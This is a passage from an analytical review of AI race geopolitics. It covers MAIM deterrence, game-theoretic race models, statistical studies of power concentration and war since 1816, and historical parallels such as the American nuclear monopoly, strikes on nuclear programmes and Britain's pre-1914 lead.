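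**The threshold.** Critics also say that MAIM has no clear threshold for sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja propose setting it at the point where a huge fleet of AIs designs its successors without human help. David Abecassis, one of the critics, replies that superintelligence could follow within days or weeks, too soon for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put the interval at months to years. They add that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. American generals, for example, have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, though nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

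Unlike a major cyberattack, a breach of the proposed line would be hard to detect. Everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, but a data centre full of automated researchers looks much like one that answers customers' questions. AI also takes over research gradually. Programming tools already do an important part of the work, so a rival could always claim that people were still in charge. Without inspections, the line would be very hard to enforce.

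Most discussions of MAIM consider only the United States and China. Hendrycks and Khoja raise the more worrying possibility that a nuclear power with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing the leaders' models. A stable balance between the United States and China would do little to reassure such a country.

### Could faster development be safer?

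Kreps takes almost the opposite view from those who want to slow AI down. She thinks the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when states know something important is coming but can't tell how far their rivals have got. In her view, the United States and the Soviet Union came close to war several times between 1945 and 1962 because each was so unsure of the other. If AI development is quick and visible, the dangerous period before AGI will be shorter. She also thinks AGI could make crises safer by helping each side predict how the other would interpret a blockade or a set of sanctions.

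Kreps's argument assumes that governments and companies can observe one another's test results and the scale of one another's training runs. A race gives them reasons to hide both, and she accepts that a state that is open while its rival is secretive may be at a disadvantage. Openness also would not prevent an attack like the one in the worked example, where A and B had perfect information and B attacked because the shift in power was large and sudden. Faster development could therefore reduce the risk of war by mistake while increasing the risk of preventive war.

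Brundage expects speed to cause accidents and crises of its own. Companies already face competitive pressure to shorten safety tests, he argues, and similar pressure could lead armed forces to automate more decisions. Two automated systems might then escalate a clash before anyone could intervene. Safeguards such as hotlines and shared ideas about deterrence made the Cold War safer, but they took many years to develop, and he doubts that governments would have that much time.

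### Races for a risky technology

Researchers use formal models of technology races to study the temptation to cut corners. Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) treats the American–Chinese race as a series of strategic choices by two players. RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* compares the race to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each follow their own interest do worse than if they had cooperated.

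For example, suppose two equal states are racing to develop AI, and each can work carefully or quickly. A quick state always beats a careful one, but a quick winner has a 20 per cent chance of causing a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0. If both are careful, each has an even chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that switches to the quick method while the other stays careful raises its expected payoff to 0.8, so both switch, and each one's expected payoff falls to 0.4.

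The result changes if losing is less bad. If the loser gets 0.7, two careful states expect 0.85 each, and neither gains by switching to the quick method, which would give it 0.8. But a state that expects the other to be quick should be quick too, because it would then get 0.68 instead of 0.56. Each state should therefore be careful only if it is at least 71 per cent sure that the other will be.

Beliefs about the race therefore matter. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence, at least judging by its public conduct, and fear that American talk of a race could prompt it to start trying. In the example, such talk would only have to push a careful state's confidence below 71 per cent.

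Concentration helps keep the race careful. With five equal states instead of two, and the loser still getting 0.7, each careful state would win only a fifth of the time and expect 0.76. A state that switched to the quick method would expect 0.8, so each would have reason to switch. Concentrating the lead in one state can also help, because a state far enough ahead to win at a careful pace would get 1 for certain and have no reason to take a 20 per cent risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued similarly in 2024 that a healthy American lead would leave time for safety work.

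But a lead large enough to make the leader careful may also provoke its rival to attack. Rendall and colleagues note that Aschenbrenner seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and would then choose to use its lead to work on safety. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the usual reasons for racing undermine themselves. If, as supporters of a race believe, superintelligence gives a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, then a rival has a strong reason to stop the leader before it wins.

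### Restraint and verified assurances

A rising state can reduce the danger by slowing its rise or by making its promises enforceable. For either to work, rivals would need a way to check what it is doing. Brundage would start with chips, because a few companies make the best ones and large data centres are hard to hide. Inspectors could track the chips, and special hardware could confirm what kind of work they were doing without revealing the details. A state that broke the rules might lose access to new chips or have its existing ones switched off remotely.

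Brundage acknowledges that counting chips would not be enough, since a count misses rented data centres, hidden uses and better algorithms. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two other contributors to the volume, explain that inspections are hard to agree on because civilian and military AI look so alike that inspectors would have to examine a country's commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would make any agreement based on chips less useful.

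A leader could also leave itself open to punishment by keeping its data centres where its rival could destroy them. The rival could then wait to see how the leader behaved, and would have less reason to attack now. Mueller considers this possible but difficult, since many private companies own the American data centres and would have to cooperate. Leaving the sites exposed also conflicts with the usual advice to protect them against sabotage. Mueller thinks rewards work best if they continue only as long as the other side behaves well, because a one-time concession gives the other side no reason to keep its promises later.

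Other measures need no agreement. Rendall and colleagues recommend that states share research on how to keep AI under control, as the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for preventing the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No country benefits if a rival loses control of a superintelligence. The effect on a race is less clear. In the invented race where the loser gets 0.7, suppose shared research cuts the chance of disaster from 20 to 5 per cent. Two states already racing would each get 0.81 instead of 0.68. But two careful states would now be tempted to race, because the quick method would give either of them 0.95 against a careful rival.

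*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI instead of trying to win the race. The country would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare defences against an opponent's new weapons. In the worked example, suppose B did the same, and its better defences held A's future chance of winning to 0.55 instead of 0.9. B would then have no reason to attack as long as A offered it enough this year.

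## Statistics: concentration and war since 1816

Formal models work out what sensible governments would do, but political scientists have also collected statistics on what governments actually did. According to Schrodt's (2004) review of *The Behavioral Origins of War*, Lewis Richardson and Quincy Wright began this work in the 1930s and 1940s, and it grew quickly in the 1960s with the Correlates of War project. That project supplies both a list of wars since 1816 and the capability figures behind CINC. Many of the studies below use one or both, so they are closer to repeated analyses of the same history than to independent tests.

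### Opposite answers in two centuries

J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey set the pattern for later studies in 1972 with *Capability Distribution, Uncertainty, and Major Power War*. They calculated CON for the major powers at five-year intervals between 1820 and 1965 and compared it with the amount of war, measured in nation-months (one state at war for one month). They reasoned that when the powers are equal, nobody can be sure who would win, which might make governments cautious or might let both sides hope to win.

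In Powell's summary of the result, an even distribution of power was associated with less war in the nineteenth century, but a preponderance of power was associated with less war in the twentieth.

Each century contributes only about fifteen readings. With so few, chance alone would produce a correlation of about 0.51 or stronger one time in twenty. Measuring war in nation-months makes the problem worse, because a few enormous wars dominate the total. Two states that fight for two months add 4 nation-months, while eight states that fight for four years add 384. The twentieth-century result therefore depends heavily on the two world wars, both of which broke out when power was fairly evenly spread. Power was more concentrated after 1945, and the strongest states stopped fighting all-out wars with each other. But nuclear weapons also arrived in 1945, and fifteen readings are too few to separate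 their effect from that of concentration.

### Concentrated power and tight alliances

Wayman used the same data to test his distinction between how capabilities are divided and how friendships are arranged. He took readings every five years from 1815 to 1965, moving three that would have fallen during a world war, and counted the wars that began in the five years after each reading. Alongside CON he used a simpler measure, the two strongest powers' combined share of all major-power capabilities. The two measures are closely correlated (0.90).

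Wayman calls a period "power bipolar" if the top two states held more than half of the capabilities. Wars were slightly more common in these periods, which made up 66 per cent of the time and had 73 per cent of the wars, but the difference was small enough to be chance. However, three-quarters of the wars that began when power was more evenly spread were large, compared with a quarter of those that began when it was concentrated.

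Those percentages imply that large wars began about twice as often per year when power was spread out, while wars of any size began about 40 per cent more often when it was concentrated. Someone most worried about a third world war could therefore prefer concentrated power, while someone who wants the fewest wars could prefer it spread out. Wayman also found that the difference in size shrinks if he sets the cutoffs differently.

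For alliances, he counted each bloc of mutually allied major powers as one pole and each unallied major power as another, then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers. In 1955 the United States, Britain and France formed one bloc. If the Soviet Union and China formed another, five powers made two poles and the index was 0.4. A higher index means looser alliances. A rise in the index tended to precede less war in the twentieth century (a correlation of −0.48) but more war in the nineteenth (0.31).

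Wayman suggests that rising hostility in the nineteenth century caused wars and also loosened alliances, because governments that expected trouble left their blocs to keep their options open. He had no data on hostility to test this. His two measures of power were almost unrelated to his measure of alliances, so a finding about power can't be assumed to hold for alliances, or the reverse, even though many writers call both "bipolarity".

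The choice of which states to count can reverse the result. In 1975, Bruce Bueno de Mesquita counted alliance clusters among all states and found that more clusters went with more war in the twentieth century. His method gave a cluster of Finland and Mongolia in 1960 the same weight as NATO. The 1950s had the tightest alliances since the Napoleonic Wars by Wayman's measure, but were among the four decades with the loosest alliances by Bueno de Mesquita's. Wayman compared his index with eight published ones and found that some pairs were negatively correlated.

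### The inverted U and the shortage of wars

The studies so far mostly looked for a straight-line relationship, in which war becomes steadily more or less common as power becomes more concentrated. Mansfield instead found an upside-down U, with wars least frequent when concentration was low or high and most frequent in between. On this account, each of the old schools is right about one end of the scale, since balance and dominance are both safer than the conditions between them.

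The opposite slopes that Singer and his colleagues found for the two centuries don't fit neatly on an inverted U. They would if the nineteenth-century readings all lay on the left side of the curve, where war rises with concentration, and the twentieth-century readings all lay on the right, where it falls. But Wayman places the lowest concentrations around 1900 and just before the Second World War, so much of the twentieth-century evidence that equality is dangerous comes from years that should have been on the safe left side. Mansfield's other finding, that the effect of inequality depends on the number of major powers, may explain some of this, but testing it takes even more data.

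Between 1815 and 1945 the European great powers fought each other in six wars: the Crimean War, the Italian war of 1859, the Seven Weeks War of 1866, the Franco-Prussian War and the two world wars. If a researcher sorts the years into three equal groups by concentration (low, middle and high), and concentration has no effect on war, each war is equally likely to fall in any group. The middle group will still get four or more of the six wars about 10 per cent of the time, and the researcher will see an inverted U that arose by chance.

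Four wars in the low group would instead suggest that equality is dangerous, and four in the high group would suggest that preponderance is. A researcher who would accept any of the three patterns has about a 30 per cent chance of finding one even if concentration and war are unrelated. A small revision to the data can also erase a pattern. If a revised steel figure moved one war out of the middle group, the remaining three would be unremarkable, because chance alone puts at least three wars there about a third of the time.

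Doing this properly would require far more wars. Even to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the risk between two equal halves of the record, at the usual 5 per cent significance threshold, a researcher would need about seventy wars. Fitting a curve would require more, and fitting one whose shape depends on the number of powers would require more still.

### Ways of finding more cases

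Researchers have found more cases in several ways, and each of them changes the question.

Some statistics on concentration and war count wars between a major power and a weaker state along with wars between major powers. Monteiro's table lists forty wars involving a great power since 1816, but most were not between great powers. Wayman's count also mixes the two kinds. These figures therefore partly measure how often strong states attack weak ones, which is a different danger from war between the United States and China.

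Another way is to study disputes in which governments threatened or used force, since only a few of these become wars. Randolph Siverson and Michael Tennefoss studied the escalation of international conflicts from 1815 to 1965 and, according to Powell's summary, found that an even distribution of power was safer. William Moul studied the escalation of serious disputes among the European great powers from 1815 to 1939 and found that a preponderance of power was safer.

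The share of disputes that escalate to war is a poor guide to the total risk of war because the power balance also affects which disputes start. Suppose 100 pairs of equally powerful states have ten disputes in total, two of which become wars, while 100 unequal pairs have two disputes, one of which becomes a war. Disputes between unequal states are then more than twice as likely to escalate (50 per cent against 20), yet the equal pairs fight twice as many wars. A study of escalation and a study of war onset would therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same events without error.

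Powell lists Zeev Maoz's study of interstate disputes from 1816 to 1976 and the work of Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman as finding no significant relation between the distribution of power and the probability of war. Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman compared explanations based on the whole international system with explanations based on particular pairs of states. Their null result is a reason to doubt that a strong effect is obvious from history. It doesn't show that the effect is zero, since a moderate effect would often fail to reach significance in data this thin.

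| Study | Period | Outcome | Safer distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singer, Bremer and Stuckey | 1820–1965 | Nation-months of war | Even in the 19th century, concentrated in the 20th |
| Wayman | 1815–1965 | Number and size of wars | Concentrated, for size |
| Siverson and Tennefoss | 1815–1965 | Escalation of conflicts | Even |
| Moul | 1815–1939 | Escalation of great-power disputes | Concentrated |
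| Maoz | 1816–1976 | Interstate disputes | No significant relation |

Another approach is to examine every pair of states in every year. *The Behavioral Origins of War*, by Bennett and Stam, does this with variables from many theories, describing the whole system, each pair and individual states, so that the theories can be compared on the same data. It identifies CON, the measure of concentration, as the strongest predictor of conflict between states.

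Such a study has far fewer independent observations of CON than its sample size suggests. A world of 100 states has 4,950 pairs, but all of them have the same value of CON in a given year. Two centuries therefore supply only about 200 yearly values, and neighbouring years are so similar that the number of independent observations is smaller still. Researchers can also mistake the effects of other things that changed slowly worldwide, such as the spread of nuclear weapons or the number of independent states, for an effect of CON.

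In *Power Concentration and Interstate Conflict*, Ray and Bentley (2010) dispute the claim. James Lee Ray co-wrote the 1973 article that set out the formula for CON, so he had little reason to belittle it. He and Bentley find that almost four decades of research produced inconsistent results and that the theoretical arguments for the connection tend to be implausible or illogical, but they don't blame the index. Their theoretical objection seems worth pressing, because it is hard to see why the division of steel and soldiers among the major powers should decide whether two small neighbours on another continent fight over a river. Such an effect needs an explanation before anyone extends it to AI.

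### Five centuries of wars

Woosang Kim's work, which includes a study of great-power wars from 1648 to 1815, favours preponderance. Karen Rasler and William Thompson's *The Great Powers and Global Struggle* (1994) covers 1490 to 1990 and separates naval power, which states used to compete across the world, from land power in Europe. In their account, the greatest wars came when naval power was dispersed and one state was gaining a dominant position on land. This supports the preponderance school on naval power but its opponents on land power.

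This approach fits AI better than CINC does in one respect, because it tracks a capability that mattered for a particular kind of competition. But even the longer series has too few cases. Thompson and his colleagues count only five periods of global war in those five centuries, the last from 1914 to 1945.

A looser definition gives many more wars. Levy (2017), in *War and Peace*, puts the average at about one great-power war a decade over five centuries, with a large decline over time. He counts three in the twentieth century and arguably none since the Second World War. (The doubtful case is Korea, where American and Chinese troops fought each other. It is a great-power war only if China already counted as a great power.)

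If great-power wars still broke out at random about once a decade, the chance of going 81 years without one would be about 3 in 10,000. At three per century, it would be about 9 per cent. The long peace is therefore strong evidence that the rate is no longer one per decade, but weak evidence of any change after 1945 if the rate was already three per century. It is even weaker evidence about concentration, since the peace has lasted through a two-power system, a period of American dominance and the rise of China.

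### Causes that run both ways

Wars change the distribution of power, which makes it hard to tell whether the distribution causes wars. The Second World War crippled Germany and Japan and left the United States with a much larger share of the world's industry. Suppose the losers then stayed at peace for twenty years. A researcher would see high concentration followed by peace, but the losers' ruined armies alone could explain that peace.

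Measuring power before the war starts, as Wayman did, removes only part of the problem. Governments that expect a war recruit soldiers and buy weapons, and two of the six components of CINC are military personnel and military spending. If a rising Germany rearms because it intends to fight in 1939, its capability share for 1938 already includes its preparations for the war. Rearmament can make power look more equal or less equal, depending on who rearms first, so no simple correction works for every case.

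The same thing could happen with AI. A government that expected a war over Taiwan might buy as many chips as it could, and concentration would then change just before the war without having caused it.

### Poor measures of power

All these studies also depend on roughly accurate figures for power, and some famous cases suggest that the figures can be badly off. RAND researchers point out that some aggregate indicators ranked the Soviet Union and Iraq as significant powers, yet the Soviet Union collapsed from within and Iraq proved ineffective in war.

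In *The power of nations*, Beckley (2018) argues that standard indicators of national power add up a country's wealth and military assets without deducting what it must spend to police, protect and serve its own people. For example, if a country has a billion people who each produce $1,000 a year and need $900 of that to live and be governed, its gross output is $1 trillion but it has only $100 billion to spare. If a second country has 50 million people who each produce $10,000 and need $2,000, its gross output is only $500 billion but it has $400 billion to spare. The first country is twice as strong as the second in gross terms, but only a quarter as strong in net terms. Beckley reports that net measures predict the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years more accurately than gross measures do. If he is right, studies that use gross measures have classified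 some unequal contests as equal and have exaggerated the power of poor, populous states such as China and India.

*Prediction, Proxies, and Power* (Carroll and Kenkel, 2019) examines the ratio used in most studies of pairs of states, one state's CINC score divided by the total for the two. This ratio predicts who wins a dispute barely better than guessing. Carroll and Kenkel's alternative, trained on past outcomes using the same underlying data, does far better. The problem is therefore partly how researchers combined CINC's components, as well as what they chose to measure.

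The old ratio may predict recorded disputes badly partly because of which states get into them. A weak state that knows it will lose can give in before a dispute begins, so the weak states that do get into disputes may have hidden strengths, such as difficult terrain or a powerful friend. The ratio could still describe power reasonably well in the cases where no dispute occurred. But this selection would hurt any measure built from the six components, so it can't explain why Carroll and Kenkel's measure does so much better.

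They also used their measure to repeat an earlier test of how power and benefits affect conflict. The risk was always highest when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power, whereas the original study had found a more complicated pattern. The new result is close to what Powell's model predicts, and it suggests that part of the confusion in this literature comes from measuring power badly and part from leaving out what states already hold.

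Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, raises a different objection, which applies even if the power figures are accurate. States tend to form in geographic clusters, so neighbours often develop together and have similar capabilities. Their shared borders are also likely to be unsettled. Equality and conflict can then appear together because both result from how the states formed.

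An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that 100 pairs of states formed side by side and 900 formed far apart. Of the adjacent pairs, 80 are equal in power, and every pair has a 5 per cent chance of a dispute each year. Of the distant pairs, 90 are equal, and every pair has a 1 per cent chance. If a researcher pools all 1,000 pairs, the equal ones have a yearly risk of 2.9 per cent and the unequal ones 1.1 per cent. Equality then appears to more than double the risk, although it makes no difference within either group.

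Gibler tested this on disputes from 1816 to 2001. The statistical relationship between equality and the start of disputes disappeared when he controlled for any one of several indicators of the conditions in which states entered the international system. He also found no relationship between equality and war in the same period. He credits a colleague with noticing that most wars are fought between unequal states and coalitions. That observation alone proves little, since most pairs of states are unequal, but his statistical tests are a serious problem for the preponderance school. They are less damaging to claims about the whole system, because he compares pairs of states and doesn't test whether unequal power among the leading states restrains all states.

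### What carries over to AI

The studies that use CINC test how power relates to war. They assume that soldiers, steel, energy and population make a country powerful, and none tests whether AI does too. A country's CINC score would not change if its AI models became ten times better on the same chips. Building more data centres would raise the score a little, but only because they use electricity, and an aluminium smelter that used as much would raise it equally.

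Applying the war statistics to AI therefore requires separate evidence of how much a lead in AI adds to a state's power. It would be a mistake to put an AI concentration score of 0.67 into an old regression to get a probability of war.

Wayman's measure combines the shares of the top two powers, so it can't distinguish two equal leaders from a single leader with a distant second. The United States holds 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 and China holds 10 per cent, for a total of 82. Two powers with 41 per cent each would get the same score. Wayman's finding that concentrated power went with smaller wars therefore doesn't show which of these arrangements is safer, the question on which the theories disagree most.

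The critiques of CINC may be more useful for AI than the war results are. Beckley's distinction between gross and net resources applies directly to compute. A country that uses most of its chips to rank videos and answer customers' questions can divert some of them to military use, but only by interrupting services its economy relies on. A net measure would estimate how much compute the government could divert, and for how long. Gibler's objection will also matter if researchers ever have enough data to compare AI leads with conflict. The United States has the largest AI lead, but it also has nuclear weapons, rich allies and two oceans between it and its main rivals. Any of these could be what keeps it out of a war, even if a statistical model attributes the peace to its AI lead.

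The biggest difference is that shares of AI compute can change much faster than the state capabilities measured in these studies. State capabilities are largely static in Gibler's data, and many of the system-level studies took only one measurement every five years. A country that stopped buying AI chips could lose more than half of its share of world compute in a single year. Theorists of preventive war expect such sudden shifts to be dangerous, but the record since 1816 contains very few shifts that fast outside the great wars, where the effect of the shift can't be separated from the effect of the fighting.

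## Historical cases: earlier leads in decisive technologies

Sudden shifts in power are too rare to study statistically, but historians have followed several technological leads from beginning to end. Three cases are relevant to AI: the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, the efforts to stop other countries from building such weapons, and Britain's industrial and naval lead before 1914. For each, we can ask how concentrated the technology was, how long the lead lasted, what the leader and its rivals did, and what ended the lead.

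### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first nuclear weapon in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For the four years in between, one country had every nuclear weapon, so the HHI was 1. The United States had only nine bombs in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948. All of them were in pieces, and a team of 39 people needed more than two days to assemble one.

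In 1946 the United States offered to give up its nuclear monopoly under the Baruch Plan. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear facilities, but the United States would have kept its bombs until the controls were working. The Soviet Union would have had to stop its own programme first and trust an American promise, and it refused. In the same year Congress cut off nuclear cooperation even with Britain, which had helped to build the bomb and went on to test its own in 1952.

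Some Americans wanted to use the monopoly before it ended. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote in early 1946 that a truly realistic America would destroy the nuclear plants of any country that was not a firm ally. Public calls for preventive war were loudest after the Soviet test. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, argued for starting a war to compel cooperation for peace. President Truman's government disowned the speech, and the air force suspended the head of its war college for similar remarks.

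The policy paper NSC-68, which officials wrote for Truman in April 1950, gives the main reasons for rejecting a surprise nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. It would probably not make the Soviets surrender, their army could still overrun most of Europe and Asia, and many Americans would find such an attack repugnant. In May 1949, a military committee had similarly estimated that bombing 70 Soviet cities would cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent but would not by itself bring about surrender.

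American officials also thought they had more time, and a leading state attacks to prevent a shift in power only if it sees the shift coming. In July 1949 the CIA put the most likely date of the first Soviet bomb at mid-1953, but the Soviet Union tested one the following month.

If moral objections were decisive, a future AI leader might be just as restrained. But if the main obstacle was the shortage of bombs, an AI leader might not face a similar limit, because it could copy a finished model as many times as its chips allowed.

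The American nuclear monopoly failed to deter a serious Soviet challenge but may have helped to keep it limited. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western sectors of Berlin. Truman sent about 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, though these had not been modified to carry nuclear weapons. Soviet forces never shot down the transport planes that supplied the city, and Stalin lifted the blockade after almost eleven months. He had other reasons for caution, since his country had lost more than 20 million people in the war against Germany.

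Espionage shortened the American lead. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb dropped on Nagasaki, and the first Soviet bomb was essentially a copy. Historians usually estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union one or two years. The Soviets still had to obtain enough uranium and build reactors to turn it into plutonium.

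The HHI barely fell when the American nuclear monopoly ended. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had perhaps one bomb and the United States about 170, which gives an HHI of 0.99. Yet the Soviet test led Truman to order work on the far more powerful hydrogen bomb within about five months. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the pursuit of a nuclear monopoly gave way to mutual deterrence. The change was slow because the Soviet Union took more than another decade to build a large force that could reach American cities.

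### Attacks on nuclear programmes

The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme, but states have attacked several others. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) compiles data on every instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear infrastructure or seriously considered doing so. Fuhrmann describes the main cases in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. Those up to 2000 involve nine national programmes, not counting some American calls in the 1950s for strikes on the Soviet Union.

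| Country with the programme | Who attacked or considered attacking | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | Britain and its allies, 1942–44 | Hit |
| Iraq | Iran, 1980; Israel, 1981; United States, 1991, 1993 and 1998 | Hit |
| Iran | Iraq, from 1984 | Hit |
| Israel | Egypt, 1967; Libya, after 1981; Iraq, 1991 | Iraq's missiles missed |
| China | United States, early 1960s; Soviet Union, 1969 | No attack |
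| South Africa | Soviet Union, 1970s | No attack |
| Pakistan | India, 1982–87 | No attack |
| India | Pakistan, 1984 | No attack |
| North Korea | South Korea, 1991; United States, 1994 | No attack |

Attackers hit three of the nine programmes. Most of the strikes took place during wars or, in Iraq in the 1990s, during the long confrontation that followed one. Only Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osiraq reactor came without warning, and Israel bombed a Syrian reactor in the same way in 2007. By then Israel had long had nuclear weapons, though it has never officially said so, and none of its Arab neighbours did. Both raids fit Burdette and Demelash's judgement that a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly than to prevent one. American conduct before 1949 does not fit it, because the United States had a monopoly and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

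Fuhrmann argues that states attack nuclear programmes that frighten them, and that their fear depends mainly on past violence with the target and on its form of government. Israel left Algeria's nuclear plants alone, partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. Every state whose nuclear programme was attacked before it had the bomb was a non-democracy, whereas Australia, Britain and France considered or built the bomb without being attacked. In the 2010 journal version of the statistical study, Fuhrmann and Kreps estimate a coefficient of 2.8 for past violent conflict, with a standard error of 1.0, and other researchers reproduced this figure from the same data and code. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 0.9 to 4.8, so the direction of the effect is fairly clear, but its size is uncertain because there were so few attacks.

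It is less clear whether the prospect of retaliation or international condemnation restrains attackers. Fuhrmann and Kreps's statistics challenge the idea that it does, but individual cases suggest that it sometimes does. The Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a plan to bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, but India dropped it at the last minute, and Indian officials feared international condemnation. American officials thought that the military consequences of striking China and North Korea would be too severe. The two kinds of evidence may be compatible, because the programmes that most frighten a state often belong to enemies that can hit back. Attackers can therefore appear to ignore retaliation in the statistics even if it worries them.

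An attack can delay a programme without ending it. In 1943, Allied bombing of a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, the main chokepoint of the German nuclear programme, set production back by a few months. After Israel destroyed the Osiraq reactor, Iraq put heavy resources into its programme over the next ten years, as the Iraqi nuclear scientist Imad Khadduri later recalled, according to *Preventing Proliferation Consequences and Alternatives to Using Military Force*, from Harvard's Belfer Center. Bombing can also drive a programme underground and give outsiders a false sense of security, according to another Belfer Center publication. Some Iraqi facilities survived the 1991 war untouched, partly because Washington didn't know that they existed or where they were.

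Iran was a harder target than Iraq or Syria because it had several important sites, including the Fordow enrichment plant inside a mountain. Israel began bombing on 13 June 2025, hitting nuclear plants and killing nuclear scientists and military commanders. Nine days later, American bombers dropped 14 of their largest conventional bombs on Fordow and an enrichment plant at Natanz. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. The strikes badly damaged the enrichment plants, but Iran then restricted inspections. Inspectors could no longer account for about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which is close to weapons grade.

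RAND's work on AI draws on this record. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three groups: protecting the target or striking first, threatening retaliation, and offering reassurance and rewards. Iran tried protection by burying and dispersing its plants, but a defender has to spend money in advance, and the attacker can still choose whatever weak point remains. Threats helped North Korea in 1994, when Washington feared a destructive war, and the rewards in a deal called the Agreed Framework ended that crisis for a time. Threats work less well against sabotage that the victim can't trace, which is one reason Mueller also classifies attacks by how extreme they are and how easily the victim can identify the attacker. President Kennedy's officials considered options against China ranging from Taiwanese saboteurs to tactical nuclear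 weapons.

RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* classifies possible responses to a rival that seems about to win the race to AGI, focusing on preventive action. It argues that uncertainty about what AGI will do could make leaders more willing to attack, or could make them refuse to risk a war over a danger they can't measure.

### Britain's lead before 1914

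Britain's lead lasted much longer than the nuclear monopoly and was far less complete. The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain made about 23 per cent of the world's manufactured goods in 1880, the United States 15 per cent and Germany 9 per cent. By 1913 the shares were 14, 32 and 15 per cent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which equals 1 when one country holds everything, was a little over 0.1 for manufacturing in 1880, compared with more than 0.5 for AI compute by country today. Sea power was more concentrated, and from 1889 Britain's official aim was a battle fleet at least as strong as the next two combined.

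Britain tried to keep its industrial methods at home by banning skilled workers from emigrating until the 1820s and restricting machinery exports until 1843, but the methods still spread. Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, memorised the machinery, sailed to the United States in 1789 and helped to build a mill there. Britain also used its lead easily against weaker countries. Its steamships, for example, helped to defeat China in the war of 1839 to 1842. Between 1815 and 1914 it fought only one war against another European great power, in Crimea. American primacy after 1991 produced a similar pattern of wars with weaker countries but not with other great powers.

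Rivals looked for ways to counter British sea power. Nuclear Policy 101's *Lecture 1* (2022) recounts how French naval thinkers of the Jeune École, or Young School, planned to starve Britain into submission by attacking its trade. Germany chose to build a battle fleet from 1898. Its designer, Admiral Tirpitz, expected a dangerous period in which Britain might destroy the new fleet before it was strong enough to defend itself. He had some reason to worry, since Britain had attacked neutral Denmark in 1807 to keep the Danish fleet out of Napoleon's hands. Admiral John Fisher suggested doing the same to the German fleet, but King Edward VII told him he must be mad.

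Britain also weakened its own lead. In 1906 it launched HMS *Dreadnought*, which was so superior that it made every older battleship nearly obsolete. Most of those were British, so Germany now had a smaller gap to close. Britain still won the new race, with 29 large modern warships in 1914 to Germany's 17, but it had to spend heavily. A large stock of AI chips similarly loses value when better chips are released.

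As Britain slowly lost its lead, its relations with other powers took different courses. It settled its main disputes with the United States, although American industry had overtaken its own, and reached agreements with Japan, France and Russia, but it went to war with Germany. That war is weak evidence that losing a lead causes conflict, because in 1914 German leaders also feared Russia, whose army and railways were improving fast. Their fear is a better example of a commitment problem than Britain's gradual decline.

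In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding explains why the United States overtook Britain. He focuses on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use and which keep improving. He argues that their main benefits come decades after the invention and go to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. He thinks it is misleading to explain their effects with an older account, in which countries rise by dominating new industries, such as cotton or chemicals, and profiting before others catch up.

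In the late nineteenth century Germany led in chemicals, but American factories went furthest in using machine tools to make interchangeable parts for products from guns to bicycles. Ding gives much of the credit to the many mechanical engineers whom American colleges trained to common standards. He finds a similar pattern in Britain's earlier rise, when France had better elite science but Britain had more skilled mechanics. In the 1980s Japan excelled in consumer electronics and memory chips, but the United States spread computing more widely through its economy and stayed ahead.

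RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* likewise describes the AI competition as a "diffusion marathon" rather than a sprint to AGI. Fearon, who expects factories and armies to adapt slowly, thinks the largest military effects of AGI may come from far more efficient weapons production. If so, a lead of a few months in the best model would matter less than one of many years in adoption, and rivals would have less reason to attack preventively.

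Ding's evidence comes from only three industrial revolutions. The United States had far more people, land and coal than Britain, so it might have overtaken Britain even with worse engineering schools. His theory is about economic power over decades, but a government would not need to spread AI through its economy to launch a cyberattack. AI could also break the pattern if it did the engineering work that slowed the adoption of earlier technologies.

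### How far the cases resemble AI

Frontier AI has something in common with both nuclear weapons and British industry.

| | Nuclear weapons | British industry and navy | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What rivals can see | Tests and large plants | Factories and ships | Data centres and released models |
| What copying requires | Designs, uranium and reactors | Skilled workers and machines | Model files or outputs, and chips |
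| Owner | Governments | Companies, except for the navy | Mostly companies |
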